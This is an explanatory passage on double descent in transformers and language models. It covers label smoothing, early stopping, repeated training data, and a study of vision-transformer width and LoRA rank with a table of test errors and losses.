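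Both translation studies used the cross-entropy loss with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct word to about 90% instead of 100%. Unlike plain cross-entropy, the smoothed loss reaches its minimum at finite scores, so a network can fit its targets exactly with finite weights, as it can with the square loss.

Early stopping makes the peak smaller, as it does for linear models. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) describes transformers of varying width, trained on 4,000 German–English sentence pairs. Their test performance showed double descent as either width or batch size changed, and the paper notes that stopping at the best moment can significantly reduce the effect. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* likewise ties the peak in transformers to training without early stopping or regularisation.

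*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that studies of how large language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not show double descent, and suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as the reason. Lu and colleagues add another reason, which is that language models see most of their training text only once. Their theory assumes that the model fits a fixed dataset until it interpolates, and they do not expect the peak to carry over to training on a stream of fresh data.

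The peak can return when the data repeat. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports on language models trained on 90% unique and 10% repeated text. Repeating text a few times or very many times did little harm, but an intermediate number of repeats damaged performance. The damage was greatest where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the loss of several models trained on 100 million tokens was higher after 200 passes through the data, then fell again with more passes. The study removed most of these points before fitting its scaling law, because the law assumes the loss only falls.

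Recent experiments show a weaker second descent in vision transformers. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, trained transformers of 12 blocks from scratch on 5,000 images in 100 classes, with 20% of the labels wrong. Each row is an average over three runs of 100 epochs:

| Embedding width | Training error | Test error | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60.5% | 87.5% | 4.21 |
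| 48 | 0.3% | 90.2% | 7.22 |
| 96 | 0% | 89.3% | 7.44 |
| 192 | 0% | 87.7% | 6.81 |
| 288 | 0% | 87.8% | 6.84 |
| 384 | 0% | 87.8% | 6.88 |

The test cross-entropy peaks at width 96, and by the widest network it has fallen by only about a sixth of its earlier rise. Ma concludes that this architecture does not complete the second descent. A ResNet trained on the same images did complete it, with a final loss well below its minimum before the peak. The transformers' test error peaks at width 48, where the network first fits almost all the training labels, and then returns nearly to its starting value. The two measures differ because the wide networks assign high probability to the wrong classes when they make mistakes. Assigning equal probability to all 100 classes would give a cross-entropy of 4.6, lower than that of every interpolating network, but an error of 99%.

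Ma's main experiments use pretrained transformers and vary the capacity of a small trainable part. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and trains an added matrix of rank r. In the smallest model, DeiT-Tiny, the final classification layer has 19,300 weights for 5,000 training images, yet training it alone gives a training accuracy of only 67%. The raw count is misleading because the layer must compute 100 class scores for each image, with only 193 weights for each class.

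With LoRA in the last six blocks and 40 epochs of training, the training accuracy passes 99% at rank 24, and the test loss peaks at rank 64. The peak depends on the training time, as the definition of effective model complexity implies. It moves to rank 32 after 80 epochs, and after 20 epochs the test loss keeps rising with rank.

Past the peak, DeiT-Tiny's loss falls slowly, from 2.10 at rank 64 to 2.07 at rank 192 and 1.95 at rank 768, which is still far above the 1.57 at rank 1. The adapter can already represent any change to the matrix at rank 192, so the improvement beyond that rank comes from a different optimisation path, not from a larger set of possible functions.

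In a similar test on 5,000 news articles with 20% wrong labels, the test loss of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, peaked and then fell. At rank 448 it was slightly below its minimum before the peak. Training the same matrices without a rank limit still gave a lower loss than any rank Ma tested.
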